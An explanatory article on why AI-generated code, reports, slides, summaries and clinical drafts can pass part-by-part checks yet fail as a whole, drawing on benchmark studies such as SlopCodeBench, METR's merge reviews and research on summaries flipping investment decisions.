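# Why AI-produced work can look right part by part yet fail as a whole, and what that does to human review

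## What does it mean for work to be right in its parts and wrong as a whole?

Code, reports, slides and images made with AI often look competent in every detail but fail to serve their purpose as a whole. Suppose a manager has to decide whether to keep selling a product, and a colleague sends her a slide made with an AI tool. Its five charts have correct numbers, labeled axes, neat matching icons and captions without mistakes. The fact that should settle her decision, that few customers buy the product twice, is in the fourth chart, at the same size and in the same colors as everything else. She looks at the slide for half a minute, finds nothing to correct, and still does not know whether to keep the product.

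Software has its own version. An AI system adds a page to a company's website, and the page works, but it lacks the login check that all the similar pages have, so a stranger who has the address can read customers' records. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, use a missing login check as an example of code that is "locally valid but globally incoherent", although their own search for that particular fault turned up no instance. (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI system that writes text and code.)

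A part-level error is a fault visible inside one element, such as a wrong number in a sentence or a bug in one function (a short, named piece of a program). A whole-level error is a fault in how the elements fit together or serve the purpose, even though each one passes inspection alone. A rough way to tell them apart is to cover up everything except one element. A misspelled caption still looks wrong, while a new web page that doesn't fit the rest of its site looks fine.

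What counts as a part depends on how the reviewer divides the work. If two sentences in a paragraph contradict each other, the error is in the whole for a reviewer who checks sentence by sentence, but in a part for one who takes in the paragraph at once. Whether an error belongs to a part or to the whole therefore depends partly on the work and partly on how much a person can inspect at once.

*SlideAudit* (2025), a collection of 2,400 slides on which people marked design flaws, shows the same division. For nine of the 19 kinds of flaw, such as text that runs off the slide, annotators could draw a box around the fault. The researchers disabled the box for the other ten, which include cluttered layouts and irrelevant pictures, mostly because such faults are "holistic or relational" and have no single location. The division isn't exact, since misaligned elements got a box even though alignment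 is a relation between elements.

### Contradiction, excess and absence

Whole-level errors come in three kinds. One is contradiction, a clash between parts that each look right. For example, a report's summary might put sales growth at 12% while the table on page nine puts it at 8%, and neither figure looks odd on its own. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter to a contradiction in 1999. One team had used English units while the other used metric ones, according to *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, a statement from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which ran the mission. The resulting error in the trajectory calculations took the craft too close to Mars. Strictly speaking, one side was at fault, since the software requirements specified metric units, according to NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009). But a person has to check the software against the requirements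 to see that, because a force in pounds looks as reasonable as one in newtons.

Excess means too many parts, as on the manager's slide, which would still be crowded if she deleted any one of its charts. The checklist for *PresentBench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems make slides, limits each slide to six bullet points and rules out decorative images that make it look busy. A seventh bullet point may be as accurate as the first six, but added to them it gives the reader too much to hold in mind at once. Kosslyn, Kievit and colleagues (2012), in *PowerPoint® Presentation Flaws and Failures*, put the limit at about four separate groups of information. Each group can contain about four smaller ones, so a reader can take in more from a well-organized slide than from a disorganized one.

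An absence, or omission, is a needed part that is missing, like the login check. It leaves no wrong words for a reader to notice. StrategyU's *Pretty slide syndrome*, an essay by a business coach, includes a tidy slide titled "Q2 Customer Update" that has a row of headline numbers, a chart of how many customers cancel on each plan, and a column of icons, but no conclusion. In the repaired version, the title states that customers on monthly plans leave at three times the rate of those on annual plans, and a line at the bottom recommends what to do about it. A reader had to know what the slide was for to see that something was missing from the original.

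The three kinds of failure can occur together, and excess can hide the other two. For example, a contradiction between two figures is harder to spot in a sixty-page appendix than in a two-page memo.

### Why agreement is harder to get than correctness

Contradictions between parts can occur in far more places than errors within a single part. A report with 20 sections has 190 pairs of sections that could contradict each other. Each section pairs with 19 others, and 20 × 19 = 380 counts every pair twice, so the total is half that. In general, *n* parts form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs.

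Suppose each of a report's 20 sections has a 99% chance of being right. The chance that all 20 are right is 0.99^20, or about 82%. Suppose also that each pair of sections has a 99% chance of agreeing. The chance that all 190 pairs agree is 0.99^190, or about 15%. So even with error rates of only 1%, the report probably has no wrong section but probably has a contradiction somewhere.

| Parts | Pairs | Chance that all parts are right | Chance that all pairs agree |
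|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 95% | 90% |
| 10 | 45 | 90% | 64% |
| 20 | 190 | 82% | 15% |
| 40 | 780 | 67% | 0.04% |

For the 20-part report to have a better than 80% chance of containing no contradictions, each pair of parts would need a 99.9% chance of agreeing, a tenfold improvement. The reviewer's work also grows with the number of pairs. Reading the report at a minute per part takes 20 minutes, but comparing every pair at a minute each takes more than three hours, and hardly anyone does it.

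These figures rest on two assumptions that real work does not meet. One is that every pair matters. In most reports, the section on office rents and the section on staff training make no claims that could conflict. If each of the 20 parts has to agree with only three others, 30 pairs remain, and the chance that they all agree rises to 74%. The number of pairs also then grows in proportion to the number of parts rather than to its square. Engineers divide large systems into modules with few connections for much the same reason.

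The other assumption is independence, meaning that a clash between one pair of sections doesn't change the chance of a clash between another. In practice, clashes come in clusters. Suppose the only error that ever occurs is that one section uses outdated figures and so disagrees with all 19 others. If that happens in one report out of ten, any given pair still agrees 99% of the time, but 90% of the reports contain no contradiction at all. Taking every number from a single spreadsheet has much the same benefit, because all the sections then use the same figures, whether right or wrong.

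So 15% is not an estimate of how often real reports are coherent. The calculation also leaves out problems that would lower the figure. Three departments may claim 40%, 40% and 30% of a budget, which adds up to 110% even though any two of the claims fit within it. Counting pairs also doesn't reveal excess or missing parts, since a missing part belongs to no pair. The arithmetic does show that a low error rate in the parts gives little assurance about the whole, and less as the work gets larger and its parts depend more on each other.

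### What reviewers, tests and approvals do

In a review, someone other than the maker looks at the work before others rely on it. For documents, this is mostly informal. A manager reads a draft report, an editor goes through an article, or a colleague looks over the slides before a board meeting. The reviewer points out what is wrong, the author fixes it, and someone eventually agrees that it can go out.

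Software teams have a more formal review procedure. A programmer edits a separate copy of the program and then opens a pull request (PR), which proposes adding the changes to the project's shared code. The reviewers are usually one or two colleagues who know that area of the code. They see a list of the changed files, with removed and added lines in different colors and a few unchanged lines around each change. They can comment on a line, ask for changes, or approve. Someone then merges the pull request, which adds the changes to the shared code. A coding agent is an AI system that reads a project, edits its files and opens pull requests with limited human direction. Its pull requests can go through the same steps, but the reviewer may be the first person to read the code.

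Automated tests run before or alongside human review. A test is a small program that runs a piece of the main program on a chosen input and compares the output with what a programmer expected. Many projects run all their tests on every pull request and block the merge if any fail. A test checks exactly the same thing every time it runs, but it covers only a case that a person or an AI system thought to write down.

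Many teams require at least one approval before a merge. An approval means that a person entitled to object did not object, but it doesn't record how long the reviewer looked or what they compared. A substantive review, which has at least one comment written by a human, leaves some trace of what caught the reviewer's attention, unlike a silent approval, which has no comments.

The web page without a login check can pass both the tests and the review. Its test signs in as a customer, opens the page and finds the right records, so it passes. Nobody wrote a test in which a stranger opens the page. The reviewer reads the added lines and finds them all sensible. The login checks on the other pages are in files that the pull request didn't change, so the reviewer isn't shown them. To notice the gap, the reviewer has to remember the site's rule about logins or open a neighboring page. Programmers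 call a rule that must hold across a whole project an invariant.

### Whole-level errors before AI

This kind of failure predates AI. People built the Mars Climate Orbiter, and people reviewed the work without catching the mismatch in units. In a remark that NASA quotes, Tom Gavin of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory attributed the loss to "the failure of us to look at it end-to-end and find it" rather than to the units themselves.

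NASA had a similar gap in its safety work on the Space Shuttle. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003), set up after the loss of the shuttle and its crew, observed that components that work adequately on their own can still interact disastrously when combined. Yet from 2001 the Shuttle program no longer required its contractor, Boeing, to analyze hazards for the whole vehicle, and Boeing analyzed them only for the sub-systems. The program's critical items list contained 5,396 separate hazards, and the Board found no adequate method, database or measure for viewing them together.

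Ordinary office work has similar problems. In a study begun in 2008, Kosslyn and colleagues collected 140 slideshows from the web and had judges score them against 137 rules drawn from the psychology of perception and memory. Every slideshow broke at least one rule about how much an audience can take in, but one bad slide was enough to fail a whole slideshow, and the rule people broke most often was only that bullet points should appear one at a time. Two narrower results are more relevant to whole-level errors. In 38% of the slideshows the judges found more or less detail than the point required, and in nearly a third the most important element was not the most prominent one. When the researchers surveyed 205 people who regularly sat through presentations, the most common complaint, and the most annoying fault, was a main point buried in irrelevant detail.

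A crowded slide or an inconsistent report from an AI system therefore doesn't show by itself that the system does worse than a person would have done. But AI may make polish a less reliable sign that someone has thought the work through. StrategyU holds that slides without a point were common at every level of business long before AI, and that AI tools make them more common because the output looks finished whether or not anyone has worked out what the audience needs to decide. This claim rests on a coach's experience, with no count to support it. It fits the complaint about "workslop", a term Willison (2025) quotes from *Harvard Business Review* for AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to do the real task.

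Another possible cause is that adding material now takes little effort. *The cost of AI Over-Gloss* (Gureckis, 2026) compares recent scientific papers with those of the typewriter era, when keeping a sentence meant retyping a page and even a single scatter plot took work with graph paper. Authors left out what wasn't worth the effort. With AI, an extra figure or analysis takes seconds, so authors include it, and readers get a 60-page appendix that still takes effort to read. Gureckis is describing his impression of his field. People wrote the papers he has in mind, and the analyses are often rigorous, but he still finds them hard to read.

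## How does AI-written code pass its checks and still break the system?

Software gets more automatic checking than reports or slides. Programmers can run tests, a type checker, which compares the kind of data each function expects with the kind it receives, and a security scanner, which searches for known dangerous patterns. But a program also depends on agreements between files, and these tools often don't check those. For example, one file may list the project's settings while fifty others read them, and most programming languages don't force the settings those files read to match the list.

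### Rules that span a project

Mothukuri and Parizi, who supplied the earlier example of a missing login check, wrote a program that checks such agreements directly. It first turns a project into eight graphs, which are sets of points joined by lines. In the import graph, for example, each file is a point, and a line runs from it to each file whose code it uses. Other graphs link function calls to the functions they call, settings to the places that declare them, and web addresses to their login checks. An invariant is a statement about these graphs, so the program can check it without running the project.

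Slightly condensed, the invariant for settings is

∀*a* ∈ *A*: key(*a*) ∈ *C*

Here *A* is the set of places where the code reads a setting without a fallback, key(*a*) is the name of the setting read at *a*, and *C* is the set of names that the project declares. In words, the project declares every setting that the code reads without a fallback.

The invariant for login checks is

∀*r* ∈ *R*: guarded_by(*r*, *M*)

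where *R* is the set of routes (web addresses that the program answers) that need protection, and *M* is the set of guards they require, such as a login check. In words, every route that needs protection has it. This is harder to check, because most projects contain no list of the routes that need protection. Mothukuri and Parizi infer it from the neighbors. Their program groups routes that deal with the same kind of thing, and if at least 90% of a group share a guard, it flags the ones without it.

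That rule has large gaps. If one route in a group of nine lacks the guard, only 89% have it, so the program can catch a single missing guard only in groups of ten or more. It also flags only routes that change data, so it would miss a page that lets strangers read customers' records. Its failure to find any missing guards is therefore weak evidence that they are rare. The researchers say it found none because most of the AI-built projects they examined set up logins once for the whole site, so no route could differ from its neighbors.

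Missing guards are one of eight categories of failure. The table shows the number of failures in each category, first in 336 generations (single answers from an AI model to a programming task) and then in 43 published projects that people built with AI tools.

| Category | What goes wrong | 336 generations | 43 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbol resolution | The code refers to a name that doesn't exist in the project | 2 | 62 |
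| Phantom internal API | The code calls one of the project's own functions in a way that doesn't match its definition | 3 | 177 |
| Dependency hallucination | The code uses an outside package that the project doesn't list or that doesn't exist | 3 | 474 |
| Configuration incoherence | The code reads a setting that the project doesn't declare | 12 | 148 |
| Resource coherence | A file or data field is missing, or a function that promises a result sometimes returns none | 29 | 270 |
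| Control flow | Some code can never run, or a loop never ends | 0 | 16 |
| Cross-file contract | Two files disagree, for example on whether a field is "user_name" or "username" | 18 | 5 |
| Missing guard | A route lacks the login check that its neighbors have | 0 | 0 |

### A website with 11 failures

One of the 43 projects, *hypertropher-app*, is a web application with 72 files. Strict type checking and security scanning found nothing wrong with it, but the graph program reported 11 failures.

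Seven of them involve four settings, three for connecting to a database service and one key for Google Maps. Several files read these settings without a fallback, and no configuration file in the project declares them. If they are missing when the application runs, the code gets the value "undefined" instead of an address or a key. The type checker reports no error because reading a setting is valid code whatever its name.

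An eighth failure is a line that loads a visitor-statistics package missing from the project's list of packages to install. Two more are functions that are declared to return a value but return nothing on some branches. The last is code placed after a return statement, where it can never run.

These 11 problems are not equally serious, and some aren't errors in how the parts fit together. A reviewer can find the two faulty functions and the unreachable code by reading one function at a time, and unreachable code does no harm when the program runs. The undeclared settings are a contradiction between files, but they may be less serious than they look, because programmers normally keep secret keys out of published code and enter them on the server. The application may therefore work for its owner and fail only for someone who copies the project and doesn't know which settings to fill in. The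 graph program reads only the published files, so it can't tell whether the owner has entered the settings on the server.

### How much the numbers show

For the controlled test, Mothukuri and Parizi took 60 tasks from ten well-maintained open-source projects and gave them to two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Of the 336 generations, 42, or one in eight, contained at least one failure, and there were 67 failures in all. Type checking caught two of them, while tests, security scanners and a simple pattern search caught none, so 65 of the 67 passed every standard check.

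That 97% is a share of the faults that the graph program found, and the researchers built much of that program to cover rules that existing tools leave out, so the figure doesn't estimate the share of all faults that standard tools miss. The comparison also left out installing the project's packages, which could have caught up to three more faults.

Tasks that cut across the project's settings, routes and data formats had the highest failure rate, about 45 failures per 100 generations, compared with 16 for tasks in a single file and 13 for simpler tasks in several files. Giving the models more of the project did not reliably help. They produced 8 failures in 96 generations when given only the task description, but 24 in 72 when also given ten files that resembled the task. Perhaps models given more of a project write code that connects to more of it, which creates more chances for error,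 but the two groups also differed in their tasks and mix of models. Undeclared settings disappeared only when the researchers supplied the files that the task needed.

The program reported 1,152 failures across 35 of the 43 published projects. Some are probably false alarms. The largest category, with 474 failures, is unlisted or nonexistent packages, and the program treats a Python package's name in the code as its name in the public registry. The two can differ. PyYAML, for example, appears in code as "yaml". The researchers didn't run the program on comparable projects written by people, so we can't tell whether 35 out of 43 is unusual.

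The controlled test has other limits. Each model had to answer from the files in its prompt, whereas a coding agent can open other files, run the program and see it crash. The two largest categories, resource coherence and cross-file contracts, account for 47 of the 67 failures. For these, the researchers adjusted their detectors until they had removed the kinds of false alarm they noticed, but nobody independently audited the failures that remained. The researchers checked the other 20 by hand.

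### Whole programs from a design

For *RealBench*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) collected 61 recent Python projects, described each one's purpose, and diagrammed its parts and their connections. They then asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, to write each entire project from these descriptions and diagrams.

In one of the resulting programs, student registration accepts data as a web form or as JSON (a common text format for exchanging data), but teacher registration accepts only the web form. Each registration function looks fine alone, but another program that sends JSON could register students and not teachers. In a second example, the project can't start because two files each load the other, although both loading lines look ordinary.

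The models were much better at producing the parts than at making them work. When GPT-4o wrote the largest projects (over 2,000 lines) in one go, it produced 92% of the parts in the design, and 81% of the parts could run. But the projects passed only 14% of their tests. Across projects of all sizes, the best model's average was 19% of tests passed.

Larger projects did worse overall, but the decline was not steady. When the models wrote the whole project in one go, they passed on average 25% of the tests for projects under 500 lines, 7% for the next size up, 16% for the one after that and 6% for the largest. The parts also depend on each other more in larger projects. In the smallest projects, 71% of the functions use no other code in the project, compared with 26% in the largest. These results fit the arithmetic of pairs, but they don't prove that clashes between parts caused the low scores.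 Many of the tests check a single function or class, so they also catch ordinary bugs, and Li and colleagues don't count how many failures resemble the registration example. The models also had only one attempt each and couldn't run their code.

### Passing tests and being fit to merge

A project's maintainers decide which changes to merge, and they consider more than whether a change passes its tests. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, compared test results with reviewers' judgments in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its solutions passed the original programmers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then read 15 of its pull requests and judged that none could be merged as it stood.

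Only four of those 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and in one the main function was wrong. Three had problems with documentation, and three with formatting or data types. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix one of the four, about a third of the time the original programmers took on a whole task. Four pull requests is a very small sample, and the judges were not the projects' maintainers.

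In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of 500 real problem reports that scores an AI system by running tests, and 265 of the pull requests had passed. The pull requests came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or an AI system had written a given change.

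The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR uses that figure as its baseline, so a model scores 50% if the maintainers accept 34% of its changes. Even after this adjustment, about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests were not good enough to merge.

The maintainers rejected changes for different reasons. Some changes fixed the reported problem but broke other code, which is a failure of the system as a whole. Others ignored the project's conventions, which a reviewer can notice only by knowing the rest of the project. But some didn't solve the reported problem, which is an ordinary bug that the tests missed. Taste or changing standards also seem to play a part, since the maintainers approved only 68% of the baseline code, which their own projects had once accepted.

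METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable changes. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises, and better instructions might have fixed many of the problems. There is little evidence on newer models. According to Hyrax (2026), a software vendor's blog, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score, 13.4%, on the hardest part of FrontierCode, a benchmark for which more than 20 maintainers wrote down their conditions for merging. Those tasks are deliberately hard, so the score doesn't show how well the model would do on everyday work.

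### What happens when agents keep extending their own code

A change can be acceptable by itself and still make the next one harder. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) measured this by having agents build 36 programs in stages. One program, a code search tool, only has to search Python files at first, but later stages add other languages and more complicated searches. An agent that writes Python-specific logic throughout the program will pass the first stage but later have to rewrite much of it. At each stage, the agent gets the new requirements and its own earlier code, but it can't see the tests or any record of how it wrote that code.

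The researchers tested 15 models over 196 stages. No model completed any of the 36 programs without failing a test. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. This standard is strict because tests from earlier stages still count, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. GPT 5.5 passed at 67% of the stages when only the features spelled out in the requirements were counted.

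The benchmark also tracks how the code changes. One measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that is in its most complicated functions. It starts from a function's cyclomatic complexity (CC), which is roughly the number of yes-or-no decisions in the function plus one. Each function *f* then gets a mass:

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √(lines of code in *f*)

Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

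Suppose a program has one function with 100 lines and a complexity of 20, so its mass is 20 × √100 = 200. It also has ten small functions, each with 16 lines, a complexity of 5 and a mass of 5 × √16 = 20. Erosion is 200/400, or 0.50. An agent then adds a feature by putting 44 more lines and ten more decisions into the large function. Its mass rises to 30 × √144 = 360, and erosion rises to 360/560, or 0.64. If the agent had written two more small functions instead, erosion would have fallen to 200/440, or 0.45, but the tests could pass in both cases.

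Agents mostly did the former. Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and the average number of functions with a complexity of at least 10 rose from 3.6 to 23.7. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages. The agent had written a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven command-line options, where a single helper function could have handled all seven. The other measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that are duplicates or match known wasteful patterns. It rose in 75.5% of the runs.

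Orlanski and colleagues also applied the same measures to 473 open-source Python projects. Average erosion was 0.34 in those projects and 0.68 in the agents' code, and average verbosity was 0.19 and 0.44, respectively. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects, so gradual decay is not unique to AI. The comparison is rough because the agents wrote small programs from scratch, the human projects were established, and no human programmers attempted the same 36 programs. The researchers also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in the agents' code, but each agent step added a whole feature, while each human step was a single saved change, which may be only a few lines.

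Agents told to avoid wasteful code started out better, but with most models the code still got worse from stage to stage. For GPT 5.5, such instructions cut average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. The researchers also cite EvoClaw, a benchmark in which pass rates fell from 80% to 38% when agents had to build on their own code across a series of 98 milestones.

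Newer agents do little better on SlopCodeBench than older ones. Snorkel AI, a data company that helped fund the benchmark and publishes its results, lists GPT 6 Astra at 16.3% by the strict standard and Claude Opus 5.5 at 14.3%. Their erosion scores, between 0.56 and 0.70, are in the same range as those of the older models.

But some of these newer models can redesign a system when that is the task. In Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark* (2026), agents had to rewrite the live collaboration system of Proof, a document editor that kept crashing because its architecture was unsound. Claude Fable 5 scored 91, between the two human senior engineers, who scored 89 and 96. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.5. This is a single task, but it suggests that the decay in SlopCodeBench may come partly from how the task is set up. The agent's job at each stage there is to add the next feature, and it is never told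 to reorganize the existing code.

### Whether other developers pay for it

Code from real projects gives a more favorable picture of AI. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, collected 19,816 files in which programmers had noted using an AI tool, and compared them with human-written files from the same projects. An automatic scanner found 0.84 errors per thousand lines in the AI files and 0.85 in the human ones. The AI files also had less duplicated code (19% of lines, compared with 26%), mostly because they shared less code with other files. But they had twice as many high-severity security warnings (0.93 per thousand lines, compared with 0.46), although slightly fewer critical ones.

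The lower duplication doesn't necessarily contradict SlopCodeBench, because the two studies looked at code produced in different ways. People using ChatGPT produced most of the files that Mao and colleagues found, and they chose what to keep and where to put it. In SlopCodeBench, agents worked alone on the same program for several rounds. Comparing files also doesn't show whether the code works as a system, since a scanner can find few errors in each file of a project even when the files don't work together.

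*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to work with. The experiment had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. In the first phase, participants added a feature to a Java web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. In the second, new participants each received one of these solutions at random and had to develop it further without AI.

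The second group showed no significant difference in completion time or code quality whether or not their predecessor had used AI. The researchers measured quality partly with CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that goes down for features that make code hard to follow, such as deeply nested conditions. A further analysis suggested that any benefit from the AI assistance was small and very uncertain. In the first phase, developers with an assistant had finished in 31% less time at the median, so the assistant appeared to save its user time without slowing the next developer. However, the first-phase groups were not random, because the researchers assigned people to AI partly by how much they already liked using it.

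This is good evidence against a large maintenance penalty for that way of working. Borg and colleagues timed people doing a realistic task. Erosion is a score calculated with a formula, and Orlanski and colleagues did not test whether code with a higher score takes longer to change. But the experiment dates from late 2024, before coding agents were common. A person wrote or accepted each piece of the AI-assisted code and had the chance to fit it to the rest of the application. The next developer extended it only once, while the agents in SlopCodeBench built on their own work for up to eight stages.

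## What does the same failure look like in documents, slides and images?

Every summary leaves something out, so omission is an easy way for a document to fail as a whole. Suppose a company's quarterly filing states that sales rose 12% and, two pages later, that most of the rise came from one large order that won't recur. A summary that includes only the growth figure will pass a sentence-by-sentence check against the filing, but an investor who relies on it will expect more growth. *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), which proposes a way to detect omissions, argues that they are hard to catch because checkers mostly examine the summary, while the missing fact is only in the source.

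### Summaries that change the decision

In *When Summaries Distort Decisions*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested how often a summary leads to a different investment decision than the full text. They took management's discussion of results from 300 quarterly filings by large US companies and had GPT-5.4 mini summarize each one in about 4% of its original length. Two other AI models acted as investors. Each read the full text and the summary three times and estimated how likely a bearish, neutral or bullish view was to be right. The flip rate is the share of filings for which the view a model rated most likely changed when it read the summary instead of the full text.

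The summaries flipped 31.5% of the decisions. Some of that is noise, since 7% of decisions also flipped when the models reread the full text. For transcripts of earnings calls, the figures were 24.9% and 5.7%.

The researchers split the filings into single facts to see what the summaries had left out. They labeled some as headline facts, such as a rise in revenue, and others as context, such as a caveat or a comparison. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% in the summaries. When they added the missing context back to summaries that had flipped a decision, the original decision returned in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of random or routine facts restored it in 16–19%. Missing context therefore seems to explain some of the flips, but probably not most of them.

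The investors in this experiment were AI models, and people might react differently to the same summaries. The researchers compared each decision with the one the model made when it read the filing itself, not with how the company later did, so a flipped decision is not necessarily a worse one. They also did not test summaries written by people, who would have to drop most of the caveats too if they cut a filing to 4% of its length.

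The share of errors that are omissions varies with the kind of document. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), an annotator rated AI summaries of clinical trials from 1 (clearly unfaithful) to 3 (fully faithful). The summaries averaged 2.71 on selective reporting but only 1.55 on unsupported claims, so unsupported claims were the bigger problem. The ratings come from one person and cover 51 pairs of outputs.

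Medical notes show the opposite pattern. AI scribes draft clinical notes from recorded consultations. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) cite three audits in which omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the scribes' errors. Clinicians leave things out too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. In the larger collection, 56% of the discrepancies were missing facts. Some of those omissions may reflect good judgment, since a short note is easier to use than a complete one.

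### Documents that contradict themselves

*A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) tests AI reviewers with a contract in which one clause sends all disputes to arbitration in Singapore, while a distant clause gives a Tokyo court exclusive power over disputes about termination. A lawyer reading either clause alone would find nothing wrong. Researchers planted the contradiction, so this example doesn't show how common the problem is.

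AI systems also produce such contradictions without anyone planting them. *ReportLogic* (Zhao, Huan and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI-written report that divides China's households into nine social strata. The report puts 1% of households in the second stratum, 10% in the third, 45% in the fourth and 25% in the sixth to ninth together, which adds up to 81%. It also puts about 80 million households in the fifth stratum, which is 25% of the 320 million households implied by its other figures. That brings the total to 106%, even without the richest stratum. No single figure looks odd, and a reader has to convert the 80 million into a percentage to notice the error.

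Zhao and colleagues picked this case from reports that had often lost in comparisons with others, so it is weak evidence about the average report. They also had three trained experts compare reports on eight aspects of their logic. The experts agreed least about internal consistency, where their agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the other aspects was between 0.68 and 0.78.

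A document can also contradict the situation it describes. Fox and colleagues report that two of three commercial AI scribes recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations. The examination findings might look normal to a later reader who doesn't know that the doctor and patient were on the phone.

### Counting contradictions in long stories

In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) counted consistency errors in AI-written fiction. They gave a range of AI models 2,000 prompts, most of which asked for a story of 8,000 to 10,000 words. An AI-based checker then searched each story for passages that contradict each other. In one story, a patient's file gives his name as Michael Johnson, but his identity card reads Robert Wilson. The checker also looked for related faults, such as a plot element introduced and then abandoned.

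Longer stories offer more chances for error, so the researchers divided by length. A story with *e* errors and *w* words gets the score

*e* / (*w* / 10,000)

and a model's score is the average over its stories. One error in a 5,000-word story, for example, gives a score of 2. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Errors per 10,000 words | Average length in words | Errors per story |
|---|---|---|---|
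| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 9,050 | 0.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 5,584 | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.52 | 8,929 | 0.37 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.54 | 3,724 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 1,241 | 0.09 |
| Kimi K2 | 1.30 | 3,227 | 0.34 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 3.45 | 1,442 | 0.38 |

GPT-5 had about one detected error in every 11 stories, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about one in every three. GPT-4o had as few errors per story as GPT-5, but only because its stories were about a seventh as long.

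Errors increased roughly in proportion to length, not to its square, which fits the milder case where each part has to agree with only a few others.

The distance between the conflicting passages depended on the kind of error. The average gap was 31% of the story for contradictions about geography, or about 2,800 words in a 9,000-word story. For confusions about who is narrating, it was under 5%. A reader who checks one page at a time could catch many narrator errors but would miss most of the geographical ones.

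The true number of errors is uncertain. Li and colleagues tested their checker on 200 stories with 1,000 planted errors, and it found 55% of the errors, which suggests that the scores in the table are too low. But *Shared Worlds, Private Minds* (2026) suggests that automatic checks can also overcount errors. Human readers checked 36 AI-written stories based on 12 of the same prompts and confirmed only four of the eight errors that an automatic judge had flagged. They also found one error that the judge had missed.

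Human readers aren't a reliable standard either. Li and colleagues paid two professional novelists a dollar per story to look for the planted errors. The novelists found only 17.1% of them according to the paper's text, but 13.9% according to its table.

All these results concern fiction, and the models in the table date from 2024 and 2025. A business report has more numbers that must agree, but its author can often copy them from a single source, whereas an AI model writing a story makes up the facts as it goes.

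### Drafts that are too long and miss the question

Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) describes a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux who wrote to her doctor about persistent nausea. An AI draft suggested changes to her diet. Her doctor instead asked whether she might be pregnant. The advice about diet may be sound, but a reply with only that advice leaves out the most important question.

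In a Dartmouth study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) collected about 146,000 message exchanges between patients and their clinicians on a hospital website. They used most of these to train AI models, then tested the models' draft replies to 700 messages. According to Patient Care Online, the drafts were often too long, failed to ask relevant follow-up questions and included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details.

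Small AI models that a hospital can run on its own computers almost never asked questions unless researchers adapted them to the task. They asked about symptoms in 2% of their drafts, compared with 36% of clinicians' replies. They assessed the patient's condition in 89% of drafts, compared with 34% for clinicians, and proposed treatment or tests in 82%, compared with 19%. Additional training on the kinds of content clinicians include raised the share of drafts that asked about symptoms to 29%.

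Seegmiller and colleagues also estimated how much editing a draft would save. Precision (*P*) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and recall (*R*) is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combined the two as

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

which is low if either is low. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with a prompt that described what clinicians usually include, scored 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing.

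For comparison, one clinician's reply scored only 0.24 as a draft for another clinician, so much of the mismatch reflects differences between clinicians and not faults in the drafts. Gemini's drafts contained 43% of what the clinician wanted, compared with 25% for a colleague's reply, although clinicians would also have had to delete slightly more (80%, compared with 74%). These comparisons are small, because the researchers tested the commercial models on only 100 partly synthetic messages and gathered replies from several clinicians for 40 of them.

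*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI drafts with the final versions of 200 clinical notes. The most common edits concerned tests and procedures (40% of the edited passages), symptoms (30%) and medications (27%). Many of these edits corrected individual parts of a note, such as replacing "one pump" of a drug with a dose of 500 milligrams.

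The researchers grouped the edits into five themes:

- correcting factual details
- adding details that a medical specialty needs
- changing how certain a diagnosis sounds
- replacing conversational phrases with medical language
- reorganizing or condensing the draft

Clinicians reorganized drafts by turning long paragraphs into lists, merging repeated text, and moving a patient's past operations to the section for them. Guo and colleagues can't say how often this happened, because their 11 labels for edits covered content, wording and tone but not structure. Some edits under the other themes also fixed errors in the note as a whole. One draft said a patient had dermatomyositis, a disease of the muscles and skin, and the clinician changed this to a suspected drug reaction after blood tests for dermatomyositis came back negative. The researchers chose only notes with at least one edit, so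 the study doesn't show how many drafts were fine without edits.

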